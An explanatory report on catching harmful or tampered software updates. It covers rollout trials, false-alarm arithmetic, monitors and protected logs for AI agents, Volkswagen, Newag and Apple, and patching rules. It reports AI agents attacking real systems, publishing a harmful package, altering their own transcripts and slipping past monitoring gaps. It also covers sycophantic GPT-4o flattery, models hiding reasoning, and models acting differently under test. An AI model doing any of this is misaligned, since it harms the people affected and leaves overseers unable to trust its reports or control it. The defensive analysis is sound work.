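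Computers crashed soon after receiving the file, so testing it on a few ordinary Windows machines would probably have revealed the problem. CrowdStrike now tests every new set of entries and releases it to successively larger groups, waiting after each step to collect measurements. Customers can also choose when and where to install these files.

Withdrawing the file kept machines that came online later from crashing, but it did not repair the ones that had already crashed. At first, people had to repair those by hand. It took until 29 July, ten days after the failure, for about 99% of the Windows machines running the software to be back online.

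### How many machines a trial needs

The CrowdStrike fault was easy to trigger, but a rarer effect can slip through a trial by luck. Suppose an update causes a visible problem on a share p of all machines, and the maker tries it on n machines chosen at random. Each machine has a chance of 1 − p of showing nothing. The chance that all n show nothing is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one shows the problem is:

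1 − (1 − p)^n

If the problem affects 1 machine in 10,000, a trial on 10,000 machines has about a 63% chance of including at least one affected machine. The chance is below 100% because some trials of this size would include two or three affected machines and others none, even though the average is one.

| Machines in the trial | Chance of at least one case, if 1 machine in 10,000 has the problem |
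|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% |

A trial of 1,000 thermostats would therefore usually miss a fault that goes on to affect 100 homes in a million.

The formula assumes that the machines in the trial are as likely to show the problem as any others. An attacker can easily break this assumption. If a tampered update acts only in one town and nobody there is in the trial, the chance of seeing the effect is zero however many machines take part. A trial can also miss a problem because of its timing. A lower frost setting does nothing in a mild October, and a one-week trial would have missed Nest's battery fault, which took about two weeks to appear. Employees and volunteers are also poor stand-ins for other users, since they may have newer homes or be quicker to fix small problems themselves.

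The formula also assumes that someone recognises the problem. If people recognise only one case in ten, the chance of detecting it in a trial of 10,000 machines falls from 63% to about 9.5%. A problem is especially hard to recognise when it also happens for other reasons. Suppose 20 in every 10,000 thermostats stop heating in an ordinary week. That number will often vary by four or five through chance alone, so one extra case caused by the update would not stand out.

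### An update that users liked in trials

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. An opinionated forum post, *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, traces the flattery to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

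OpenAI said in early May 2025 that the update had done well in its standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test specifically measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update.

A larger trial would probably not have helped. The flattery was common enough to show up in a small trial, but the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A thermostat maker could make the same mistake by comparing only complaints about the clock, which would fall after the update even if the frost setting was wrong.

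Restoring the old version has limits too. The forum post also links GPT-4o to serious harm to some users after the withdrawal. If that is right, the older version may have had a milder form of the same fault, and comparing the two versions would understate it.

On its alignment blog, OpenAI accepts that some failures appear only in real use. It describes a method in which AI models read conversations and look for subtle signs that an answer did not help, even if the user did not notice a problem. This method could find faults that nobody thought to test for. It may be worse at detecting flattery, because a flattered user may not seem dissatisfied.

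### Why most alarms are false

Makers can also use anomaly detection, in which a program learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when something differs. If a thermostat usually contacts the maker's server four times a day and starts doing so every minute, the program reports it. The method can catch harm that nobody has seen before. But most unusual events are harmless, so false alarms can make the real ones hard to find, as they can with AI code reviewers.

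Suppose 10 out of a million changes are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful changes but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag nine harmful changes and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, investigating them all takes about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year for one person.

A better detection rate would hardly help here, since detecting every case would add only one more true alarm. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in 12 would then be real.

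Anthropic faced this problem on a much larger scale when it searched its records for further incidents. The incidents it already knew about consisted of only seven test runs, while the first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. No team of people could read that many, so the reassuring result depends heavily on the judgement of Claude, which reviewed them.

Running several checks in a row can reduce false alarms. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's own agents. It starts with activation probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal calculations, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. In the example above, a second check that kept 90% of the true alarms and cleared 99% of the false ones would leave about eight true alarms and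 100 false ones. A person could deal with those in a few days. However, a harmful change that the first check misses never reaches the later ones.

People can also dismiss a correct warning. In August Anthropic reported that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

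### Three ways to watch an AI agent

Anomaly detection works for any software. Companies can also have monitors check an AI agent's actions and written reasoning, before or after it acts.

With live blocking, a monitor checks each action before it runs. Anthropic built such a monitor for its tests after the July disclosures. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Auto mode, a setting in the company's coding tool Claude Code, also blocks dangerous actions, but it gives the agent the reason and lets it try something else. After three refusals in a row, it prompts the user.

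But every false alarm interrupts useful work. If a monitor wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, an agent that takes 1,000 of them will be blocked about ten times on average. Its chance of finishing without being blocked is about 0.004%, by the same formula as for machines in a trial. A company may be tempted to make the monitor less strict or turn it off.

In later review, a monitor reads the record of a session after it ends and sends suspicious cases to people. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI used this method for its internal coding agents in March. A later reviewer can take more time and see the whole session, which helps when each step looks harmless on its own, but the agent has already acted by then, so the review can't interrupt it.

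Monitors can also read the agent's written reasoning, live or later, which can reveal a purpose that its actions alone do not. If an agent lowers a frost setting, its reasoning may show whether it wanted to save the battery, misread the instructions or expected the pipes to burst. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the blogger Henry (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that if its current reasoning monitor had been running in July, it would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI is judging its own system with hindsight, but the claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly.

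This evidence may become less useful. If training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to hide its real reasons. Anthropic tries hard to avoid such training, but found that it had done so by accident in a fraction of training runs. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

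Activation probes might help because they examine a model's internal calculations rather than what it writes. Henry points out that no published report describes anyone examining the main OpenAI model's internal calculations during the July incident. By late October, OpenAI was using probes as the first layer of its monitoring. Anthropic examined its own models' internal calculations and found only weak evidence that their statements sometimes differed from their internal state, so these methods are probably not yet good enough to determine what a model intended.

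### Which monitors would have caught Claude?

Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of the first three incidents in which Claude attacked real systems:

| Monitor | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New blocking monitor | Stops attempts to leave a test environment | Reliably caught the behaviour |
| Hacking classifiers | End a session that looks like a cyberattack | Would have blocked all three incidents |
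| Auto mode | Refuses individual dangerous actions | Would have stopped two of the three |
| Later review | Looks through the record for sabotage and extreme recklessness | Would have flagged two of the three |

Later review would probably have missed the most serious incident, in which Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI. Anthropic found that a model's biased reasoning could mislead this monitor. The internal research model's written reasoning helped the monitor catch another incident, which it would probably have missed if the model had not noticed the harm it had done and written about it.

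Auto mode would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's attack looked too much like a normal hacking exercise, which auto mode had instructions to allow. In a small number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a refusal by trying something similar, and auto mode refused again. Anthropic did not test enough to know how often Mythos 5 would eventually have succeeded.

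The results of the two best-performing monitors need the most cautious interpretation. Anthropic built the new blocking monitor in response to the incidents, so its success in catching them is weaker evidence that it would catch new kinds of misbehaviour. The hacking classifiers react to the instructions for a hacking exercise before the model has done anything, although they still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each incident when given only the model's actions. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers or auto mode in hacking tests because they would flag too much legitimate activity.

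The test is also an imperfect guide to how well a monitor would catch tampered updates. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, which gave a monitor many chances to detect a problem. An agent that changed one frost setting during a normal task might give the monitor only one. Planting such changes in realistic tasks would be a better test. OpenAI tests its system on simulated attacks as well as recorded incidents, but the simulations include only the kinds of attack that the people or models designing them devise.

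A monitor cannot check activity that it does not receive. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported gaps that could in principle have let agents avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July. According to *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (Claims Journal, 2026), OpenAI says it has since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

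### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

Later review depends on an accurate record of what the AI did. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that today's AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from people, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. Logs are little help if the agent can change them, so he wants companies to protect the systems that record and display agents' activity as carefully as their most important security systems.

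According to Henry, METR found that OpenAI's agents had altered small parts of some of their own transcripts during the July incident, and could not rule out that it had missed more skillful alterations. OpenAI found that its monitors' logs were intact. Both findings could be true, because the altered transcripts may have been copies that the monitors did not use.

The basic protection is to send each log entry immediately to a separate machine where the agent has no account. That machine accepts new entries but does not let the sender change or delete old ones. If someone later takes control of the agent's computer, they can send false entries from then on, but the earlier ones survive. Numbering the entries makes gaps visible. Each entry can also include the hash of the one before it, much as in a transparency log, so that if an old entry is changed, its hash no longer matches the one stored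 in the next entry.

It is safer still to record the activity outside the agent's computer in the first place. The server that runs the AI model can save every action the model requests, and network equipment can record every connection. Even an agent with full control of its own computer could not stop either. The company should also make sure the same AI system does not administer the log server.

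Protected logs preserve whatever an agent wrote, including false statements. Rein recommends treating agents' transcripts, reasoning and other output as untrusted. A reviewer who reads "changed only the clock" in a log should still check the changed files.

Thermostats have the same problem, because the firmware that controls the heating also reports the temperature. A tampered version could let a house freeze while reporting 18°C. The maker's server would store the false reading unaltered, so someone would need a separate thermometer to find the error.

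### When later review is too late

An agent may keep running long after a monitor raises an alarm. Rein links to an OpenAI case in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours.

Such a delay matters if people can't undo the harm. If an agent adds a bad line of code that nobody has released, a programmer can easily remove it the next day. But if pipes have burst, a company has lost its only copy of some data, or a secret has reached strangers, later review can help only with repairs and preventing a repeat.

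It therefore makes sense to reserve live blocking or human approval for the few actions that can do irreversible harm, such as sending an update to every home, deleting backups or turning off a log. Most other actions can wait for later review. Limiting live checks also keeps false alarms manageable, because a monitor that checks ten actions a day and wrongly blocks 1% of them interrupts someone about once every ten days.

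Releasing an update in stages can make slower review safer. Suppose an agent releases the lower frost setting on a freezing evening and staff read its log the next morning. If the update went to 1,000 homes first instead of a million at once, only those 1,000 spent the night at risk, and staff can stop the release before it reaches the rest. The wait between stages should therefore be at least as long as the review takes.

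## Finding a hidden change by its effects in the world

Independent measurements, such as readings from a separate thermometer in the bedroom, matter most when the maker itself approved the harmful change, because the maker's signatures and internal reviews won't reveal it.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

US law limits a car's emissions of nitrogen oxide, a polluting gas. Regulators tested new models in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised these tests. The software kept emissions within the limit during a test and weakened the exhaust cleaning on the road.

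The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the study that exposed this. It wanted to use American cars to convince European lawmakers that diesels could be clean, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), who worked on the study. It hired a team at West Virginia University for about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes how the team put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on set routes in California. One car also travelled nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State.

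One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount on the road, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Both had passed tests in the laboratory of California's regulator, CARB. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the instruments and routes were probably not at fault.

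The team ran its tests in the spring of 2013 and delivered its report on 15 May 2014. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating almost 16 months later, on 3 September 2015, and only after regulators had threatened not to approve its 2016 models. In between, its staff gave regulators a series of false technical explanations, though one employee told CARB part of the truth in August 2015, against instructions. About 585,000 cars sold in the United States had the software, according to the plea agreement published by the U.S. Department of Justice.

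In December 2014 Volkswagen announced a software recall of about 500,000 cars that was supposed to fix their high emissions. Angry Bear's *Volkswagen* (2015), a blog post about a letter from the California Air Resources Board (CARB), reports that emissions fell somewhat but stayed above the limits.

Volkswagen also used an update to improve the cheating. Some cars had broken down, and engineers suspected that the software was staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They made the software check whether the steering wheel was being turned, because drivers don't steer during tests on rollers. Volkswagen installed this update in existing cars during maintenance in about 2014 and told regulators and customers that it would improve the cars. It is unclear from the plea agreement whether this was the recall update, though the timing and description fit.

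A rule requiring two people to agree to every change would have made no difference, because managers approved the software. In 2006, engineers took their objections to a senior manager, who told them to go ahead and not get caught. Another manager approved the steering check in 2013.

In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues examined 926 versions of engine software, many of them from Volkswagen's website for repair shops. They found a potential cheating function in 406 versions, covering eight years. The function compared the distance a car had travelled with the time it had taken, and left test mode if the result matched none of the official tests. It matched some of those tests so closely that it is hard to believe this was an accident.

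The function was called "acoustic condition", which sounds like noise control. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that car makers had written any of the code. The supplier, Bosch, wrote it, and the car makers adjusted it by changing stored values. A reviewer at Volkswagen who looked only at program code could therefore have missed the decision to switch the cheating on.

### Newag's trains in Poland

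In 2022, several Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after maintenance at SPS, an independent workshop. RailTarget reports that when SPS coupled a working train to a stranded one to tow it away, the working train stopped too. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS faced penalties of several thousand zlotys a day.

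The most obvious explanation was that SPS had made a mistake during the maintenance. But according to Railway Supply, trains in another region began to fail before anyone had sent them for repair. SPS then hired Dragon Sector, a group of security specialists, who copied the software from the trains' controllers and analysed it.

They found instructions that locked the trains under particular conditions (Woźniak, 2024, *Newag admits*). Some trains locked when satellite positioning placed them at an independent workshop, and some locked after standing still for 21 days. One train locked itself every year on 21 November and 21 December and unlocked on the first of the following month. An independent workshop had planned to service that train in November 2021. Poland's national computer emergency team considered the findings trustworthy.

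Newag denies building in any locks. It said its source code contained no such function and suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software. Yet Newag states in its own lawsuit that Dragon Sector installed no modified software. Dragon Sector unlocked the trains by changing stored values, and did not unlock those that would have needed new software. It also says nobody can update these trains over the internet or a mobile network, according to Railway Technology. If so, whoever installed the locks needed direct access to the controllers, which leaves far fewer suspects but doesn't show who did it.

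Independent investigators could test Newag's denial by rebuilding the software from its source code. If the result matched the software on the trains, the locks would have come from Newag's source code or build tools, but if it differed, someone might have added them later.

Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector for copyright infringement and is asking for almost six million zlotys (about €1.4 million). The trial began on 28 August 2024. Newag (2025) argues that the analysis was unlawful because none of the analysts, SPS or the railway was an authorised holder of the software. Krechetov and Savenkova report in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and damages.

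Prosecutors in Kraków are running a separate criminal investigation. In February 2025, a state secretary at the justice ministry told parliament that the evidence so far did not justify treating the case as a crime of endangering many people or valuable property by interfering with data (Myrcha, 2025). The prosecutors still had the case in May 2025, according to the infrastructure ministry (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The copyright trial depends largely on whether Dragon Sector was allowed to look at the software, so the judgment could leave unresolved who wrote the locks.

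### Apple's slower iPhones

In January 2017 Apple released iOS 10.2.1, an iPhone update whose original notes mentioned bug fixes and security. That December an iPhone 6s owner wrote on Reddit that the phone had become much faster with a new battery. John Poole, whose company makes the speed test Geekbench, then compared scores that users had uploaded from phones running different versions of iOS.

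In the version before iOS 10.2.1, most iPhone 6s scores clustered around one normal value. Under 10.2.1, additional clusters appeared at lower speeds. iPhone 7 scores changed in a similar way, but only from iOS 11.2. The average of all the scores would have fallen only modestly, since many phones still ran at full speed. The separate clusters suggested that the software was deliberately holding some phones at fixed lower speeds.

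Poole published his charts on 18 December, about eleven months after the update. Two days later Apple confirmed that it slowed some phones at moments of high demand, to keep them from shutting down if a worn battery couldn't supply enough power. It later apologised for how it had communicated this, cut the price of a new battery from $79 to $29 and let users turn the slowing off.

Apple's reason is plausible. The company had said in February 2017 that the update greatly reduced unexpected shutdowns, so customers knew about the benefit but not the slowdown. Some critics suspected that Apple wanted people to buy new phones, and the speed scores fit both explanations.

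### What made detection possible

| Case | Measurement | Comparison | Access | Why someone looked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Portable gas analyser on the exhaust | The same cars in the laboratory | Cars on public sale | ICCT wanted to show that diesels could be clean |
| Newag | Whether the trains moved, then a copy of their software | The same trains before maintenance | Trains in the workshop | SPS faced penalties for each day of delay |
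| Apple | Speed test | Scores under earlier versions | Phones belonging to users | An owner noticed what a new battery did |

Nobody can take the earlier measurements after a change has been made. Poole had them only because users had been uploading their scores for other reasons. Volkswagen's cars had contained the cheating software since they first went on sale, so the researchers had no earlier version without it and needed to compare the cars with the laboratory results instead.

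A separate instrument is not enough if the software can detect when it is being measured. CARB's laboratory instruments were accurate and Volkswagen's software could not alter them, but the software lowered emissions whenever it detected the test. People should therefore take at least some measurements during ordinary use. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the settlement required Volkswagen to test cars on the road with the same type of portable instrument that had exposed it. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* describes seven steps for finding suspicious emissions software by testing the vehicle, without reading its code.

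Poole's evidence was easier for a phone maker to manipulate, because a speed test runs on the phone it measures. A maker could program the phone to recognise the test, and some Android phone makers have done so to get better scores. Tests of AI models have much the same problem, since a model may behave differently when it infers that it is being tested.

### Power grids, payments and medical devices

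Anyone with a suitable meter can measure a power grid's frequency at an ordinary socket. A serious imbalance between supply and demand changes the frequency everywhere on the grid, so a control room's software can't conceal it. Individual machines need their own sensors, and protective switches that work even if the control software sends the wrong commands. Stuxnet, a piece of malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while operators saw normal readings it had recorded earlier. A speed sensor with its own display could have shown them the centrifuges' actual speed.

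Safety systems can also be attacked. In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and staff found out because the controllers shut the plant down. An operator should therefore not let the same AI agent or update channel supply both the control software and the safety system meant to restrain it.

Two organisations can check payments through reconciliation, which means comparing their own records of the same transactions. Totals should agree to the penny once both sides have allowed for payments still in transit. This makes reconciliation far more sensitive than most physical measurements, which can also change for ordinary reasons such as warm weather. The protection disappears if both organisations run the same tampered software, or if one AI system keeps both sets of records and explains away the differences.

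Hospitals can check an infusion pump by collecting the fluid it delivers and measuring the volume. To check radiotherapy machines, some hospitals irradiate small detectors and send them to an outside laboratory, which reads the dose. These checks happen only occasionally. If a hospital inspects a pump once a year, a lasting fault that starts on a random day will go unnoticed for six months on average.

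A physical barrier can act before a software fault causes harm. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, partly because of software faults. An older model, the Therac-20, had a similar fault, but separate hardware stopped the beam. The maker had left that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software.

### Effects too small or slow to notice

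Suppose a thermostat update makes homes use 1% more gas for heating, and heating use typically varies by 30% from one home to another. By a standard calculation, the thermostat maker would need about 14,000 homes with the update and 14,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it instead measures how much each home's use changed from the year before, and those changes vary by only 10%, it needs about 1,600 homes in each group.

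An effect one tenth as large needs 100 times as many homes, or about 160,000 in each group even with the earlier records. That effect would add one euro to a household's €1,000 annual heating bill, which nobody would notice, but it would cost a million such households a million euros a year. D'Argenio and Köhl similarly point out that emissions software in one car does little harm, but the combined effect of many cars on people's health is statistically significant.

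Slow changes can escape notice if the maker compares each version only with the one before it. If each new version uses 1% more gas than the last, gas use will have risen 22% after 20 versions. The maker should therefore also compare new versions with a much older one. Once an update has reached every home, old records may be the only comparison left.

### A bug, a person or an AI system?

Even a large, well-measured effect does not show who caused it. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the legal limit, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to the University of Michigan. The makers said that legal exemptions covered their software. Other evidence, such as emails, records of meetings and the company's admission, settled the Volkswagen case.

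Blaming the wrong party can do great harm. Britain's Post Office treated shortfalls shown by its Horizon accounting software as theft by the people who ran its branches, and courts convicted more than 900 of them. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, the software's supplier, could change branch accounts remotely without the branch knowing.

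Ordinary bugs are so common that one suspicious detail rarely proves sabotage. Suppose there are 1,000 accidental faults of a certain kind for every one that an AI system planted. If investigators find a clue that is 50 times as likely to appear with a planted fault as with an accidental one, the fault is still 20 times as likely to be an accident as sabotage. A second, independent clue of the same strength would make sabotage 2.5 times as likely as an accident.

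For the thermostat's lower frost setting, investigators could look for the following:

| Evidence | Points to a bug | Points to a human decision | Points to AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The task reasonably led to this part of the code | A person asked for the change, openly or secretly | Nobody asked for it, and the agent's logs show that it made the change |
| Conditions | The fault also appears where it helps nobody | The harm serves someone's interest, like locks at rival workshops | The harm fits an aim that appears in the agent's other work |
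| Explanation | The author seems not to have known about the effect | Messages show that people knew and hid it | The agent's reasoning mentions the effect but its report leaves it out |
| Repeating the task | The error varies, or appears equally often where it is harmless | The change disappears without the person's instruction | The change returns without any such instruction, mainly where it does harm |

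The last row describes a test that investigators can't run on human suspects. They can give fresh copies of the same model the same task hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, much as Anthropic did after Claude's attacks. For example, they could tell half the copies that the software is for a demonstration model with no heating attached. A model that misunderstands frost settings should make the same mistake in both groups. If it lowers the setting only for real homes, a misunderstanding becomes much less likely.

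A replay works only if the company kept the exact model, instructions and files, and even then a model that detects the investigation may not repeat the harmful behaviour. Someone could also have given the model a harmful aim by tampering with its training, and the agent's logs would then show the sabotage but not who was behind it. An intruder using a stolen agent account could leave misleading traces, so investigators need records from the server that ran the model to confirm that the model produced the change.

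When the evidence does not establish the cause, investigators should record it as unknown instead of calling it a bug by default, so that they can reopen the case if similar ones turn up later.

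## Fast patching, careful checking and who is responsible

The owner of a thermostat can't wait to see a winter's gas bills before installing the clock fix, because the old version may have a security hole that attackers already know about. But waiting would give other people time to discover any tampering with the update. AI makes this conflict worse, because attackers can use it to exploit known flaws faster and software makers use it to write more of the updates.

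### Repairs that can't wait

On 10 June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for federal civilian agencies to fix security flaws. One reason CISA (2026) gives is that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched machines.

For each flaw, an agency asks whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and whether it would give them total or only partial control. *How CISA's BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization* (DePinto and Wang) lists the deadlines for all 16 combinations of answers. The deadline is three days for five combinations, 14 days for six and 60 days for three. For the other two, the repair can wait until the machine's next major upgrade. CISA gave agencies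 180 days to start meeting these deadlines (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). That period ends on 7 December.

In three of the five most urgent combinations, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in, since a patch would not remove an intruder. An agency that wants more time to test a patch has some flexibility, because taking a machine off the internet can change the deadline for patching it, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA releases binding operational directive on prioritizing security updates based on risk*.

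Four months later, an emergency in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, showed why the deadlines are so short. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) announced repairs on 21 October for two critical flaws, either of which let a stranger run code on a server under the right conditions. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several of the bugs in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them. This year the security team Calif used AI to help build working attacks. The largest web hosts then received the repairs privately before the public release.

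The secret was mostly kept, but Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports attack attempts from 17 October, followed by mass activity shortly after the public release. A website owner who waited a week as a precaution would have been exposed during that activity. Whittaker found no initial wave of mass break-ins, although many servers still lacked the repairs at the end of October. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The lack of mass break-ins doesn't settle this, because it could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the early repairs worked.

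One of the repairs was also incomplete, and PHP had to correct it in November, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). If part of a flaw can accidentally remain open after months of private preparation, a deliberate defect in an urgent repair could also get through.

### Letting a new version age

A waiting period, often called a cooldown, stops a tool from adopting a new version until it has been public for a set time. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, now waits three days by default, except for security fixes. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack in which someone stole an npm maintainer's login and published harmful versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. Together these packages had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The harmful versions were online for about two hours,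 long enough for an automatic tool to adopt them.

Few projects chose to delay updates before a delay became the default. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot between July 2025 and April 2026 had adopted one. Seven days was by far the most common delay. Many projects adopted it because an automatic security checker recommended it, and the researchers did not measure whether it prevented any attacks.

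The best measurement comes from Santos-Grueiro, who reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish a total of 41 harmful versions of existing packages. These versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them and a seven-day wait 40, so most of the benefit comes on the first day. Nobody knows when the registry removed the remaining version.

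Less formal counts give similar results. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a review by William Woodruff in which eight of ten attacks had a window of less than a week. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* estimates that a seven-day wait would probably have blocked 11 short-lived attacks, but would not have helped with SolarWinds or event-stream, a JavaScript package that stayed compromised for about two months in 2018.

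All these counts include only attacks that somebody found, and they depend on how quickly people find them. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) examined malicious packages published from 2015 to 2019, which were available for an average of 209 days (median 67) before anyone publicly reported them. A seven-day wait would have been much less effective then, and it would become less effective again if AI agents learned to write harmful changes that scanners couldn't recognise.

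*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* adds the moral objection that people who wait rely on others to install the new version first and get hacked. If everyone waited seven days, nobody would be hacked in the first week, so there would be no victims to notice the attack. This objection is only partly right, because security companies scan new packages for harmful code, as they did with the one Claude published. In the first LiteLLM attack, however, the warnings came from users.

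The same article proposes a queue in the registry itself. Each new version would wait a few days before the public could install it, while scanners examined it and the maintainers received a notice. This is fairer than asking each user to set up a wait, and it protects people who have never heard of the problem. The notice would alert maintainers to a release they did not make but, like a transparency log, would do much less against an AI agent they had authorised.

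### Comparing the policies with numbers

Suppose a company's software dependencies get 10,000 updates over several years. One has been secretly altered and will lead to a break-in if the company installs it. Another 100 repair serious security flaws. Suppose also that other people find and remove 90% of tampered updates within seven days, and that attackers have a 0.2% chance of exploiting each unrepaired flaw during a seven-day wait.

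If the company installs everything at once, it can expect one break-in. If it waits seven days for everything, it can expect 0.1 break-ins from tampering and 0.2 from unrepaired flaws. The last column assumes that attackers are ten times as likely to exploit a flaw, as they might be during an emergency like PHP's:

| Policy | Expected break-ins, 0.2% risk per flaw | Expected break-ins, 2% risk per flaw |
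|---|---|---|
| Install everything at once | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wait seven days for everything | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Install security fixes at once, wait seven days for the rest | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Delaying every update is better than installing every update immediately, as long as the risk per flaw is below 0.9%. Installing security fixes immediately and delaying everything else is better than either, because only 1% of versions skip the wait and those are the ones for which waiting is most dangerous.

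These numbers are invented, and two of the assumptions strongly affect the result. The first is that people would find most tampered versions within a week. If they found only 10%, which seems more realistic for something like a lowered frost setting, delaying every update would lead to 1.1 expected break-ins even at the lower risk per flaw, which is slightly worse than not waiting at all.

The calculation also assumes that tampered versions are no more likely than others to be labelled as security fixes. If they always were, the separate policy would give no protection against them. The author's description should therefore not be enough to skip the wait. Dependabot bases its security updates on GitHub's database of known flaws, so a new version doesn't qualify just because its author calls it urgent. Companies can also release an urgent fix to a small group of machines first and extend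 it to the rest within hours.

### What three sets of rules require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, including thermostats but not cars. Its reporting requirements took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements take effect on 11 December 2027. Cars fall under UN Regulation 156, which the EU and many countries apply but the United States does not.

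The US has loosened its rules for companies that sell software to the federal government. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a requirement that suppliers sign a form stating that they followed secure development practices. Each agency now decides what proof to require and may still use the form.

| Rules | Who must act | Checks and records | Reports and deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
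| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The maker | From December 2027: assess risks, test the product, check components made by others and list at least the main ones | Warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of an exploited flaw or severe incident, send details within 72 hours and a final report later. Tell affected users. |
| UN Regulation 156 | The vehicle maker | Check each update's compatibility and effect on safety. Record its purpose and the systems it affects. | Go to the approval authority before releasing an update that affects what it approved. Tell drivers about updates sent over the air before and after installation. |
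| US federal supplier rules | The supplier, as its contract requires | Depends on the agency | Many defence contractors must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. Other deadlines depend on the contract. |

The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible. That should make it easier to install urgent fixes immediately and delay other changes.

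### When no human attacker is involved

None of these rules specifically addresses a harmful update that an AI agent wrote on its own initiative, so their general wording has to cover it.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a flaw counts as "actively exploited" only if a malicious actor has exploited it, which probably excludes an AI agent acting alone. The definition of a severe incident is broader. It includes an event that leads, or could lead, to malicious code in a product, and it doesn't specify the code's author, so a backdoor planted by an agent would probably count. A lowered frost setting is harder to classify, because it looks like an ordinary setting and damages the heating more than the product's security. The reporting duties are less than three months old, so the courts have had little chance to settle such questions.

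The 24 hours also start only when the maker becomes aware of the incident. If staff correct the frost setting and record it as an ordinary bug, the maker may never report it. The deadline limits how long a company can keep quiet about known sabotage, but it doesn't speed up detection.

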